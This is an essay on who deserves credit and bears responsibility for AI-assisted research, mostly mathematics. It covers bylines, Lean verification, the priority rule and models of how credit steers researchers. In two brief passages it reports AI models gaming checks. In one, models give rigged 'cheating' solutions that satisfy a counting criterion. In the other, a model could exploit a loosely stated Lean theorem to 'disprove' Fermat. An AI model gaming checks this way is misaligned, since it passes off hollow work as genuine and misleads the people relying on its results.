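# Credit and authorship in AI-assisted research

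## Credit, authorship and the part AI now plays in research

Credit in research is recognition for a contribution, such as a name on a paper, a citation, a prize, a job or a public reputation. Researchers have quarrelled over it for centuries because their careers depend on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply ideas, code, text and sometimes entire mathematical proofs, which raises the question of who deserves credit for that work and who is responsible if it is wrong. Many of the sharpest cases come from mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof, so people can agree that a result is correct but disagree about who deserves credit for it.

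### What credit consists of

The sociologist Robert Merton defined recognition as "the giving of symbolic and material rewards" by scientific peers. *The reward system of science* sets out his view that recognition both motivates researchers and supports their careers. *Authorship, citations, acknowledgments and visibility in social media* (Mongeon, Quan-Haase and colleagues, 2018) treats all four as parts of one reward system, though they reward different people for different things.

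Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem using a lemma from a 1995 paper, and a colleague spots a gap in the first draft. The mathematician is the author, so their name goes in the byline, under the title. Authorship means being named on a paper as someone who contributed substantially and is responsible for its content. The 1995 paper gets a citation, which is a reference to earlier work. Its author had no part in the new paper, may dislike it, and is not responsible for it. The colleague gets an acknowledgement, a line of thanks for help that falls short of authorship.

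Priority is recognition as the first to obtain a result. A researcher who independently proves the same theorem a month later usually gets far less recognition for it, however good the work. Prizes, posts and grants tend to come later, from committees that consider more than priority.

These markers leave a patchy record. *Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (2026), a post from Loughborough University's Centre for AI in Education, describes a doctoral student who supplies the central idea of a grant proposal but is not eligible to lead the bid. Once the bid is funded, the paperwork links the idea to the senior researcher.

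### The two jobs of a byline

A byline gives authors both credit and accountability. Accountable authors can answer for a work, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong or dishonest. Citations and prizes give only credit. In medicine, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the guidance of an international committee of journal editors, ties authors' credit to responsibility for what they publish. Mathematicians have the same convention. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) lists among the discipline's values that authors "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness". López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, extends this responsibility to a proof's exposition and originality.

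With human authors, contribution and accountability went together almost automatically, because whoever found the argument could explain it and had a reputation to lose if it failed. An AI system can supply the decisive step of a proof, but it holds no post, and nobody can call it in two years later to defend the claim or withdraw it. Journals generally refuse to list AI systems as authors for reasons of this kind. The people accountable for a proof may therefore not have contributed its decisive step.

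In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on ten long-standing open problems from an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and, as authors do, took responsibility for their correctness, but they stated that the system had generated the mathematical arguments. In their view, claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the results came about. OpenAI sells AI systems, so it has an obvious interest in crediting the model. Two months earlier, Alper and colleagues had complained of publicity that overplays automated tools and undervalues the human work behind them.

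Those ten papers are AI-generated, meaning the system produced the substance. In AI-assisted work, a human directs the project and contributes to its substance, and the same split appears on a smaller scale. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a mathematical scientist's essay on detecting AI text, reports that the model GPT-5.6 Pro connected the question to statistical hypothesis testing, proposed early structures and titles, found candidate literature and drafted portions of the text. The scientist is still the only listed author, on the principle that "contribution and authorship are different roles" and that accountability stays with the human.

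*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same distinction between scientific credit and legal responsibility, arguing that an AI system could earn the credit without carrying the responsibility. The system would need to have produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof and the central interpretation, in a discovery that would probably not have happened without it. Alper and colleagues reject this outright and hold that both credit and responsibility stay with humans. The disagreement depends on whether credit is a record of what caused a discovery, in which a machine can appear, or a reward that motivates people and builds their careers, which achieves nothing when given to a machine.

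Hiring and promotion committees also use a candidate's past papers to predict their future work, and AI makes this harder. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, point out that judging the quality of work is different from deciding who should get credit for it, and that universities do both at once when they hire or promote. If a committee cannot tell which parts of a strong paper are the candidate's work and which are AI's, the paper is still strong but is much weaker evidence about the candidate.

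### What AI systems do in research

Researchers use AI to search and summarise literature, write and debug code, design experiments, propose hypotheses and draft manuscripts. Only some of this work is clerical. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, writes computer programs and "evolves" them towards better answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems during 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36. The mathematician Geordie Williamson told the magazine that he could now run a computer experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks just two years earlier.

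By the end of 2026 that looks modest. OpenAI said that finding the solutions to its ten problems cost roughly $2,000 in computing at its own prices. On arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before publication, the share of mathematics submissions that declared a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August, according to figures cited by Cosme Llópez (2026) in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*. OpenAI alone has released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts.

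No group of human readers can get through output on that scale quickly, which is why so much now rests on machine checking.

### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A person or AI system writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as code, and a core component called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and the libraries it uses. Writing the proof of a major theorem in Lean used to take experts years. In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days.

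Lean's editor will show a theorem as proved even if it relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. The Lean reference manual therefore advises listing every axiom the theorem depends on and looking for any beyond Lean's three standard ones. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to trick the user, and describes a stricter check for them. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement rather than a similar one.

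Once Lean has checked a proof, an error in the logic is very unlikely. As the mathematician Terence Tao puts it in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Lean therefore replaces part of the accountability that used to rest with the named authors, but the rest still needs a person.

The kernel checks the statement in the file, but someone has to make sure that this is the statement people care about. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, illustrate the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem is false unless the natural numbers start at 1, which is usually left unstated. If they start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI system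 could use it to produce a flawless Lean "disproof" of Fermat. According to Cosme Llópez, some of the Lean versions in OpenAI's large release appear to prove weaker results than the accompanying papers claim.

A correct proof of the correct statement can also miss the point of the problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 open problems. In many of them, the task is to find a natural rule that assigns a value to each object in a family, so that the number of objects with each value matches a given list of coefficients. Anyone can rig a rule that works by sorting the objects into piles of the right size. Lean could certify that the totals match, but mathematicians would understand no better why they do. OpenAI's internal models returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. The team considers 10 of these genuine and at least 4 some form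 of cheating, and needed mathematical judgement to tell the difference.

Tao breaks the life of a result into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up so that others can follow, the field digests and accepts it, and textbooks eventually absorb it in a cleaner form. Lean handles the second stage, but that doesn't ensure that anyone understands the result. Cosme Llópez asks what it could mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on a result, with proper attribution, should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

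A Lean check also does not show where an argument came from or whether it is new, because the kernel checks borrowed and original arguments in the same way.

### Who might receive the credit

Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, ran into this problem with two colleagues and two researchers then at Google DeepMind. They were studying ways of placing spheres inside certain geometric spaces, and they asked a system built on Google's Gemini model to prove a simple case. Its proof was elegant and revealed a structure that the mathematicians had not seen. They used that structure to work out how the general argument should go, sketched it, and had the system fill in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked in Quanta Magazine. He thought he would have found the proof himself, given time, but then said he wasn't sure.

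Leaving aside the system itself, three parties have a claim to credit. The user chose the problem, wrote the prompts, and may have seen what the output was good for, as Vakil's group did. The company built the system. Mathematicians wrote the papers it learned from, over many decades.

How much credit each party deserves depends on the case. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepts that a company may be the right author when its staff obtain a result with a model that nobody outside can use. Once the company releases the model, he argues, it becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves a problem with it need only disclose having used it. As for the people whose work is in the training data, he points out that researchers cite the work they rely on without making the people who wrote it co-authors.

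That answer is reasonable, but citation only works if someone knows what to cite. Castellacci and colleagues note that generative models blend patterns from enormous numbers of documents without keeping links to them, and Klowden and Tao wonder whether ordinary citation can cope with hundreds or thousands of "hidden" contributors. Sometimes an expert can identify the sources afterwards, particularly if the expert helped write one of them. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. It also reports that Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, explained the result on a public forum and called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

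Cainelli and colleagues instead divide the credit among the people who choose the problems and run the model, the company that trained it, and the people who work through its output, rewrite it and explain it to others. They want the profession to value this last contribution more.

These claims raise the questions of whether the worth of a result depends on who gets the credit, and who should be named when a person, a company and a long line of earlier authors have all contributed to it. On the first question, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, holds that the main value of a verified theorem should not depend on how it was found. But it also warns that researchers who expect less credit for AI-assisted work may stop declaring the assistance.

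## Is a result worth the same whoever gets the credit?

People who think that credit makes no difference to the worth of research can put their case as a short argument:

1. A theorem or a cure is as true and as useful under one name as under another.
2. The value of research lies in its results.
3. So the value of research does not depend on who gets the credit.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász gives the strongest version of the thinking behind this view in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the shared blog Proofs and Prompts. He is answering colleagues who want to keep AI away from certain open problems, or out of mathematical research altogether, because they think the point of mathematics is the slow human work of understanding it. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI, but who say that running the experiments and learning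 from them is what really matters. He argues that if mathematicians' problems have no value to the wider public, it is hard to say why anyone should pursue them, and that if the problems do matter, as he believes, shutting out a route to the solution works against the public good. He also compares his opponents to a coachman who feels threatened by the first cars and protests that the real goal of travel was the journey.

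Juhász is writing about who does the work, but his comparison fits credit even better. A cancer patient gains as much from a drug whether its discovery won a professor the Nobel Prize, earned a company's staff a bonus or brought no one any reward. If the name on the paper changes and nothing else does, only the person whose name was removed is worse off.

The weak point is "keep everything else the same". Credit affects what people do next, so moving it usually changes other things too.

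### Truth, usefulness and trust

A theorem is equally true whoever gets the credit. Its usefulness can depend on the name attached, because people only use results they trust, and a name can be a reason for trust. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalls that colleagues began quoting one of his hardest theorems based on partial documentation, expert opinion and their "belief in me". A stranger with the same argument would have waited longer to be quoted. Tao notes that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

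Trust in a mathematical result depends much less on reputation now that Lean can check proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified it the next day, so nobody had to take Alpöge's word for it. Mathematics is unusual in this way. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that anyone can check a proof, whereas researchers in other fields must ask an AI company for access to check its claims. Doctors still have to trust that the people who ran a drug trial collected the data honestly.

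For a machine-checked theorem, then, the first line of the argument holds almost without exception.

### What research produces besides results

The claim that the value of research lies in its results is much weaker. Research produces at least four things worth having, and moving the credit affects them differently:

- **The result itself** is a true statement or a working treatment. Once it exists and people trust it, moving the credit does nothing to it.
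- **Human understanding** means that people know why the result holds and how to use the idea elsewhere. Credit can change this indirectly, because somebody has to do the explaining and may want recognition for it.
- **Later work** includes the theorems, treatments and new questions that the result makes possible. Credit can change this a lot, by drawing people into an area or driving them out.
- **Fairness to contributors** changes as soon as the credit moves, even if nothing else does. A company that cheats the discoverer of a drug may cure just as many patients, but it has still cheated someone.

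People have long disputed how much understanding matters compared with results. Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, thought understanding was the whole point. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and their proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought few of the critics seriously doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to know why it was true, which the calculation didn't explain. Collas goes further and calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work, with human understanding as its product.

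Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a more moderate view. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but not satisfied until he saw why the answer was true. Yet he insists that just knowing a statement is true has value, "sometimes enormous". That seems right, and even Thurston concedes in his essay that people sometimes want an accepted theorem only so they can quote it and rely on it.

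A defender of the independence argument can reply that understanding is a result too. Juhász says that mathematics should advance public knowledge and understanding, and he assumes that the AI supplies a proof people can read and learn from. But this reply changes the meaning of "results" halfway through the argument, which works only if a single meaning makes both of its claims true. If "results" covers only theorems and cures, it is false that all the value of research lies in results. If it also covers understanding and later work, it is no longer obvious that results are the same whoever gets the credit.

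### How Thurston emptied a research area

Thurston's own career suggests that later work can depend heavily on credit. He began with foliations, ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have a foliation, and published the most important of them. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. They advised one another to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and soon Thurston moved on too.

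He thought the subject still had good questions, and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed. He gave two reasons why they left. His papers relied on background that few readers shared, so newcomers struggled to learn the proofs. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but they wanted to understand things for themselves and, "in our credit-driven system", needed credit for theorems of their own.

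When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed notes to about 1,200 people, put most of his effort into explaining definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove. This "left room for many other people to pick up credit", as he put it. Other mathematicians found their own proofs of his main theorem, some of which led to new mathematics, and the area thrived.

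This evidence is Thurston's own recollection of two subjects. Between them he changed both how well he explained his work and how much credit he left for others, so we can't tell which made the difference. Even so, the foliations episode suggests that credit can matter even when it goes to the right person. Thurston had proved the theorems and deserved the recognition, yet mathematicians still left the field.

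Some students are similarly discouraged. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, Gireeja Ranade describes a once very motivated student who no longer feels like making any effort because "the models can do everything with just a prompt". Another came to her office hours asking for "therapy" after OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations. But these students are reacting to what AI can do and might feel just as discouraged if the results were credited to a professor, so their reactions are better evidence about AI's effect on motivation than about credit.

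### The theorem Bessis never wrote down

In Thurston's case the proofs existed but were hard to read. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning company, describes how credit can stop a proof from being written. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he recalls working out what he considers his best theorem on the morning of a conference talk, with only enough time to add it to his last slide as an informal remark. He was too busy afterwards to write a clean proof and hoped that some bright young mathematician would do so. Nobody did, he thinks because he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

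Before the talk, anyone who discovered and proved the theorem would have had priority. Afterward, the same person would have been filling in the details of Bessis's theorem, which takes about as much work and earns much less recognition. As a result, everyone else has a claim without a proof. The independence argument rests on comparing the same result under different names, but here the credit may have determined whether there was a usable result.

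Bessis is guessing about other people's motives, and mathematicians can easily overlook a remark on the last slide of a talk. His essay also contains a counterexample. He once posted a paper that introduced a new framework but left out hundreds of pages of routine groundwork, and he never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians later supplied much of the missing material in a 700-page book. People will evidently finish someone else's work if it gives them something new to build on and publish.

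He argues more broadly that mathematicians have long run a "theorem economy", in which proving a hard theorem can make a career, while definitions and explanations get almost no credit. This worked tolerably well because anyone who solved a famous problem had usually invented a new idea to do it, so rewarding the theorem also rewarded the idea. His own reputation came from solving a classical conjecture, but he thinks the harder work was a definition in the paper he never submitted. Tao similarly argues that solving problems, building theories and training students used to advance together, so mathematicians could treat success at one as a sign of success at the rest. An AI system can solve a problem without building theories or training students.

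Bessis's main example involves Math Inc, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. The community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had spent several years working to put Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning theorems on packing spheres into Lean. Math Inc drew on this work, went quiet, and then announced its own complete version. Its proof was correct and the first to be finished, but no one could reuse its 200,000 lines of code as written, and Bessis argues that there was "no social reward left" for cleaning them up. The theorems are now as certain as Lean can make them, but the community still doesn't have the clear version it wanted, one that others could build on.

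The comparison between theorems and money has limits. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, replies that neither paper counts nor citations alone determine how good or employable a researcher is. If so, someone who tidied up Math Inc's code might still earn colleagues' respect, or a job, without any claim to priority.

### One proof under four bylines

Suppose a research area has about a hundred mathematicians and one well-known open question. A 60-page proof that answers it appears online, correct, clearly written and checked in Lean. To see what credit changes, we can vary only the byline, which might name a young researcher called Ines, a team of five, a company, or nobody.

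On Tuesday the four versions barely differ. The theorem is equally true and everyone can use it. Ines gets a full inbox and some invitations to speak, or the five people on the team share that attention, or the company gets good publicity. With no byline, readers who get stuck on page 40 have nobody to ask. Collas makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's August 2026 results, whose manuscript names no co-author a reader could write to. If Ines did the work and the company took the credit, the byline is already as unfair on Tuesday as it will ever be, even though nothing else has changed.

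A company can still answer for its work. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, all credited only to the company, and within days had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. It is less clear whether a company will still answer questions about a particular proof after the staff have left and the model is obsolete.

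Ten years later, whether Ines got credit could make a large difference. Thurston noticed that a mid-ranked mathematician who proves an important theorem often becomes much more productive afterwards. He suggested three causes: greater confidence, more attention from colleagues, and a new way of thinking that works on other problems. Ines would gain the new way of thinking from doing the work, even if her name were left off, but the confidence and attention would come from the credit. With the credit, she might by then have students of her own working on the next question.

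When a team of five proves the theorem, all five can explain and teach the proof, although each gets a smaller share of the credit. Thurston would probably have approved. He compared mathematics to soccer, where one player scores but the rest of the team makes the goal possible, and he thought a group's shared ideas often make a theorem almost inevitable before anyone proves it.

The company's version could be worth more or less than an individual's. The proof hasn't made anyone's career, but no individual dominates the area either, and outsiders can still make their names by improving it. For example, in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, according to Liu, and Lance Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity that the Princeton mathematician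 Will Sawin soon sharpened the result in his own paper. But that problem was famous, and obscure results among the 722 may not attract anyone.

It is hardest to predict how the anonymous proof would fare. Anyone could write the standard account of it without competing with its discoverer, but nobody would have a personal reason to promote it, correct it or train students in it.

The name on a paper matters less over time. In a post on the Leiden Declaration, the blogger profbachman points out that mathematicians cite the work they rely on directly, but seldom the earlier work behind it. After ten years, many people will cite a textbook or a later paper and may never see the original byline. By then, what matters is who has learned the proof and what they have done with it.

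I have assumed that the proof is readable, and this probably matters more than the byline.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a named person behind it, but it exists only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. In April, Bessis had imagined a very similar case, a two-million-line Lean proof of the same conjecture from an AI company, as the "nuclear scenario" for mathematics. Mathematicians can read OpenAI's manuscripts, although these have no named author.

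The Riemann hypothesis may also provide a test of Bessis's claim about lost incentives. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof appeared online. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo himself describes the draft as far from ready. A repaired version might help many people understand why the hypothesis is true, though it would not make anyone more certain that it is. If Bessis is right, few mathematicians will want to spend years repairing the draft now that they can no longer be the first to prove the hypothesis.

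Some mathematicians want to change the rewards so that such work still earns credit. Timothy Gowers proposes giving more credit to people who explain machine results and connect them to the rest of mathematics than to people who generate them, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Liu likewise ranks people who understand a solution and help others understand it above those who obtained it with AI, and far above those who built the tools. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) suggests replacing authorship with "co-ownership". Any mathematician who could show that they understood a paper as well as an author would could claim a share in it, even years after publication. Under that rule, mathematicians could still earn credit for Ines's theorem after the first day. Journals would have to test each claimant's understanding, though, and Weinreich admits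 that this would take an immense amount of time.

### Human achievement and handmade goods

Some people value a proof partly because a person found it. Juhász thinks a human proof can keep its value as a human achievement, as handcrafted products do, and that such work can exist alongside AI-assisted mathematics. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva also see personal and cultural meaning in a mathematician finding a theorem through their own insight, although the Acuavivas would judge the theorem separately.

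People may value a research result as a human achievement as well as for its usefulness, just as buyers pay extra for a handmade bowl that holds no more soup than a factory one. Labeling a factory bowl "handmade" only deceives them. Similarly, giving someone credit for a result doesn't make it their achievement, but it can hide who achieved it or make it look as if a person achieved something they didn't. People who value achievement therefore have a particular reason to want credit to be accurate.

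Weinreich illustrates this with an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which guarantees either a win and a loss or two draws. Nobody would admire the novice's win. Weinreich fears that mathematicians who pass on AI-written proofs will likewise have their names on results that don't reflect their own ability.

He also thinks that doing mathematics is an end in itself, much as an athlete's job is to play well and not just to win. He wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* replies directly that people who care about the applications of mathematics cannot turn down discoveries just because AI made them. Juhász's cancer example illustrates the same difficulty. Human achievement is a good reason to admire a proof, and perhaps to pay some people to keep finding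 proofs, but it is a poor reason to make everyone else wait for an answer they need.

### Caring only about impact

A researcher who cares only about impact might seem to have to accept the independence argument. In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) judged OpenAI's October release by the size of the advance and suggested that it marked probably the biggest day of scientific progress in history. On this view, it doesn't matter that the manuscripts have no human authors.

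An impact-minded researcher should be indifferent only to her own share of the credit. She should care a great deal about everyone else's, because it affects whether they stay in the field, explain the result and build on it. Sometimes she should give credit away, as Thurston did in his work on three-dimensional spaces. He already had plenty and said that he felt no strong need to compete for more, but a researcher on a two-year contract may not be able to do the same.

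How much it matters who gets the credit depends on the result. Juhász's cancer cure is the best possible example for the independence argument, because patients benefit from a drug without understanding it. Most theorems need more work before anyone benefits. Tao notes that many applications only become feasible once mathematicians have fully understood the underlying theory, and it is hard to know in advance which theories those will be. *Math after AI* points out that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought number theory had no military use, yet it now underlies public-key cryptography. The more work people must do to understand and develop a result before it does any good, the more its eventual value depends on who gets the credit.

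## How the prospect of credit steers researchers

Credit mostly influences research before a result exists, while researchers are choosing a problem, picking a method and deciding how much to tell their rivals. Two equally able communities can make different discoveries because they expected different rewards. Philosophers have built several models of how this happens, which are simple enough to work through by hand. The models help explain why AI might make researchers more secretive.

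### The priority rule and the Matthew effect

Philosophers of science call the custom of rewarding only the first finisher the priority rule. Robert Merton showed in 1957 that scientists have long worried about priority, and Remco Heesen retells two of Merton's examples in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017). When Galileo saw in 1610 that Saturn looked like a triple star, he announced it as an anagram, which let him prove later that he had been first without helping anyone else who owned a telescope. The French scientist François Arago insisted that finishing "about the same time" as someone else proved nothing, because priority could depend on minutes.

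The rule gives researchers a strong reason to hurry and to publish a finished result at once, but also a reason to keep an unfinished one quiet. This secrecy conflicts with another of Merton's observations, that scientists think they ought to share. He called this norm "communism", under which findings belong to the community and their discoverer owns only the recognition. Heesen cites surveys in which more than 90% of scientists recognise the norm.

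Credit also tends to go to people who already have it, so when a famous scientist and an unknown one make similar contributions, the famous one usually gets more of the recognition. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argues that recognition adds to eminent scientists' self-assurance, which encourages them to look for risky but important problems. He suspected that a similar process concentrates money and talent in a few places. AI may well strengthen that process. The mathematician Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complains that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took millions of dollars' worth of computing on models that nobody outside the company could use. He worries that access to computing will decide who can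 do leading research.

Researchers who lose a race to publish usually lose less credit than the priority rule suggests. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them, with dates, in a public database, so the records show when two teams were racing and which one lost. The losers usually publish anyway, in somewhat less prestigious journals, and their papers collect a little under half of the two teams' combined citations. Structural biologists expect a larger penalty. Racing also harms the work. The proteins that look most important attract the most competitors, and teams finish those structures faster and less accurately.

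In most of the models below, the loser gets no credit, so the models overstate the pressure on researchers. But researchers act on the penalty they expect for losing, and in this field at least they expect a harsh one.

### Twenty chemists and one prize

The rush for credit can help a research community as well as harm it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build tinker-toy models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so rational chemists who seek the truth rather than credit all choose X-rays. In Kitcher's story they have still not found the structure, because only the models would have revealed it.

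An example with invented numbers shows the harm this can do. Suppose twenty chemists can use either X-rays or model-building. X-rays have at most a 50% chance of success, however many chemists use them, and model-building has at most a 30% chance. Each extra chemist adds less to a method's chance than the one before. (Kitcher's formula is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's maximum chance of success, n is the number of people using it, and k, here 0.2, sets how quickly the chance approaches that maximum as people join.) Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances can be added.

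If all twenty researchers work on X-rays, the chance that somebody finds the structure is 49%. If nine of them build models instead, the chance rises to about 70%, because the last few people on X-rays add almost nothing and the first few model-builders add a lot.

Now suppose that the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all twenty use X-rays, each has a chance of about 2.5%. A chemist who leaves to build models alone has a chance of 5.4%, although everyone agrees that her method is worse. Others follow her until nobody can gain by switching, which happens with fourteen on X-rays and six on models. The community's chance of success is then 68%, within two percentage points of the best achievable, without anyone planning it.

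This works less well when a method needs a critical mass. If model-building is hopeless until five people are doing it, the first chemist to leave X-rays gains nothing, and the community can stay stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a group of students at once. An AI company is an extreme case of such a director, since it can put a thousand agents on a neglected method in an afternoon, though whether it will depends on what it hopes to be known for.

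Kitcher also assumes that the chemists know the odds and are all equally talented, and he accepts that ambition is only one reason researchers keep working on unpopular ideas. Stubbornness and loyalty can have the same effect. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift.

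In Kitcher's model the prize goes to a single winner, and Michael Strevens explains why that might be sensible. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) he treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate researchers among projects. He argues that the priority rule allocates them well when other people gain little from a second success, such as a second team finding the structure of the molecule.

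The philosopher Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that this assumes the first success is reliable. If published findings often fail when repeated, a second success is valuable, but the priority rule discourages people from attempting one.

Romero's objection mostly doesn't apply to a theorem checked in Lean, because nobody needs a second team to confirm it. But a second proof may be the one that people can understand, as with the alternative proofs of Thurston's theorem that led to new mathematics. Strevens's condition therefore holds if the aim is to know that the theorem is true, but not if the aim is to know why it is true.

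AI may also weaken the spreading out of researchers that Kitcher's argument relies on. Castellacci and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics shrank by 4.63% and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, as AI users moved towards the areas with the most data. The personal gains may partly reflect productive researchers adopting new tools sooner. Even so, chasing papers and citations seems here to have drawn researchers to the same areas, rather than spreading them out as in Kitcher's model.

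Castellacci and colleagues also report that leading models from four providers tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with error correlations above 0.8. If each of Kitcher's twenty chemists asked a different model which method to try, they might all get the same bad advice.

### The race to build a laser

The priority rule gives researchers less clear guidance on when to publish. Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, describes the choice Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes faced in the summer of 1958, when they had worked out on paper how a laser would operate and meant to build one. They could publish the idea or keep their lead. They published and applied for a patent. Publishing early protected their claim to the idea when another scientist, Gould, filed a similar application in March 1959 and lost to them on priority. But it also started a race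 among American laboratories and gave their competitors crucial help. In May 1960 a rival, Maiman, built the first working laser.

Other scientists clearly gained from their decision. Boyer uses a model to study when such a decision also benefits the person who makes it. In the model, two scientists work through a chain of steps, and whoever publishes a step first gets credit for it. Publishing a step lets the rival catch up completely, which is harsher than real life, where authors keep some know-how to themselves.

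A simplified version of the race shows the trade-off. Alice and Bob work at the same speed on a two-step problem. Alice has finished the first step and Bob has not. Bob publishes each result as soon as he finds it.

If Alice publishes, she gets the credit for the first step and then has an even chance of winning the second. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second step before Bob finishes the first, in which case she gets the credit for both. Otherwise Bob publishes the first step, Alice loses the credit for it, and each has an even chance of winning the second.

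If each step is worth 1 unit of credit, Alice earns 1.5 on average by publishing and 1.25 by hiding. If the second step is worth 3 instead, she earns 2.5 by publishing and 2.75 by hiding. The two choices earn her the same average credit when the second step is worth 2.

Boyer proves the general version. A selfish scientist should hide the first step when v₂ is greater than v₁ × (2 − p)/(1 − p), where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the first and second steps and p is the chance of completing a step in one period of time. For hard problems p is small, so the second step must be worth about twice as much as the first. A selfish scientist should also hide the first step if the second is roughly twice as easy. When all the steps are equally hard and equally valuable, a selfish scientist does better by publishing each one as soon as it is done than by saving them all for the end.

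That conclusion matters because Strevens, in later work that Heesen discusses, treats sharing before discovery as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone shared, but each scientist does better by keeping quiet, so Strevens thinks scientists need something like a social contract to make them share. Heesen replies that credit alone is often enough. He extends the race to any number of scientists, who may differ in speed, and any number of stages. He proves that rational credit-seekers will all share if no later stage earns any of them more credit per expected hour of work than an earlier one does.

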